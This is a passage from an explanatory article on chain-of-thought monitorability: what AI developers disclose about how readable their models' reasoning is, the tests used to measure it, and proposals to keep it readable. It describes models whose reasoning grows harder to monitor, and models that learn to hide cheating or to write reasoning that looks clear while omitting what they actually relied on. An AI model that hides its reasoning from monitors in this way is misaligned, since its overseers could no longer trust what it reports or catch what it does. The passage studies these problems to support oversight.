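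A decision record therefore shows that grounds for the decision existed and that someone could have checked them before the money moved. Companies often require no more than this from a human clerk, whose motives they can't read either. But a clerk who is deliberately generous to friends can still produce flawless paperwork, and an agent can do the same.

### Asking developers to preserve readable reasoning

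A shop can require an agent to write, but only the companies that train models can influence whether the writing stays informative. Korbak and colleagues made three requests to these companies in July 2025:

1. Develop standard tests of how well people and monitors can follow a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, along with the methods and their limitations.
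3. Take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

They made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because that might push companies to train it to look safe.

OpenAI built a suite of monitorability tests, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of its datasets, along with code for calculating g-mean², in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a less demanding method, in which a language model grades existing reasoning for legibility and coverage. Coverage is roughly whether the text includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. There is still no common standard, because each company uses its own tests.

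Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They started with 21 possible indicators, scored each for usefulness and practicality, and settled on five. All three companies got the same marks:

| Indicator | What a company would disclose | Current reporting |
|---|---|---|
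| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, each for a different way reasoning can mislead | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

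OpenAI was the first to report uplift with a regular model release, for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. But even the "full" disclosures use different tasks and measures, so a developer can't use them to compare a Claude model with a Gemini model. Most of the figures also come from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning.

The companies do report when their models become harder to monitor. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, although the model's reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and OpenAI listed the decline in Astra's monitorability among the main points of its *Safety overview* (2026).

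The third request has had the least visible effect, because OpenAI released Astra anyway. The release doesn't necessarily violate the proposal, under which companies should weigh monitorability against other factors and may accept a small loss of it for a large gain in alignment. OpenAI reported such a gain, saying that Astra stayed within its permissions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also said it took the trend seriously, and Davies and Bearman conclude from the case that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

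Korbak and colleagues also suggested that a company could go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. For a leading model, that could mean giving up some of the ability the company had just paid for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a milder version, in which a developer forgoes a slight improvement in capability because it would make the reasoning much less legible. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors.

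OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the content of its models' reasoning, but found that it had accidentally graded some of it during reinforcement learning. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence largely reassuring, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the additional worry the incident would otherwise have caused.

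Some researchers want to train models to produce readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability an explicit goal in the later stages of training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* advises against training on its own scores, because a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it was meant to. A model could learn to write reasoning that graders find clear and complete while leaving out what it actually relied on. Baker and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised admissions of cheating. Training for monitorability would be safer if the reward depended on whether a monitor correctly identified what the model had done, but a company can calculate that reward only for behaviour it already knows how to detect.

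Since Astra's release, the proposals have become more demanding. Davies and Bearman describe one by Greenblatt and colleagues, under which companies would report a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and have outsiders verify the figure. This would reveal the effect of running layers several times. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-authored the 2025 paper, would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability doesn't suffer. draganover asks every leading company to publish how its models' ability to work without written steps changes as their base models improve, as OpenAI did in November.

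If companies adopted all of this, the shop could choose a model whose reasoning had done well in tests. The shop would still need the provider's permission, or a log of its own, to read what that model had written about the coffee grinder.
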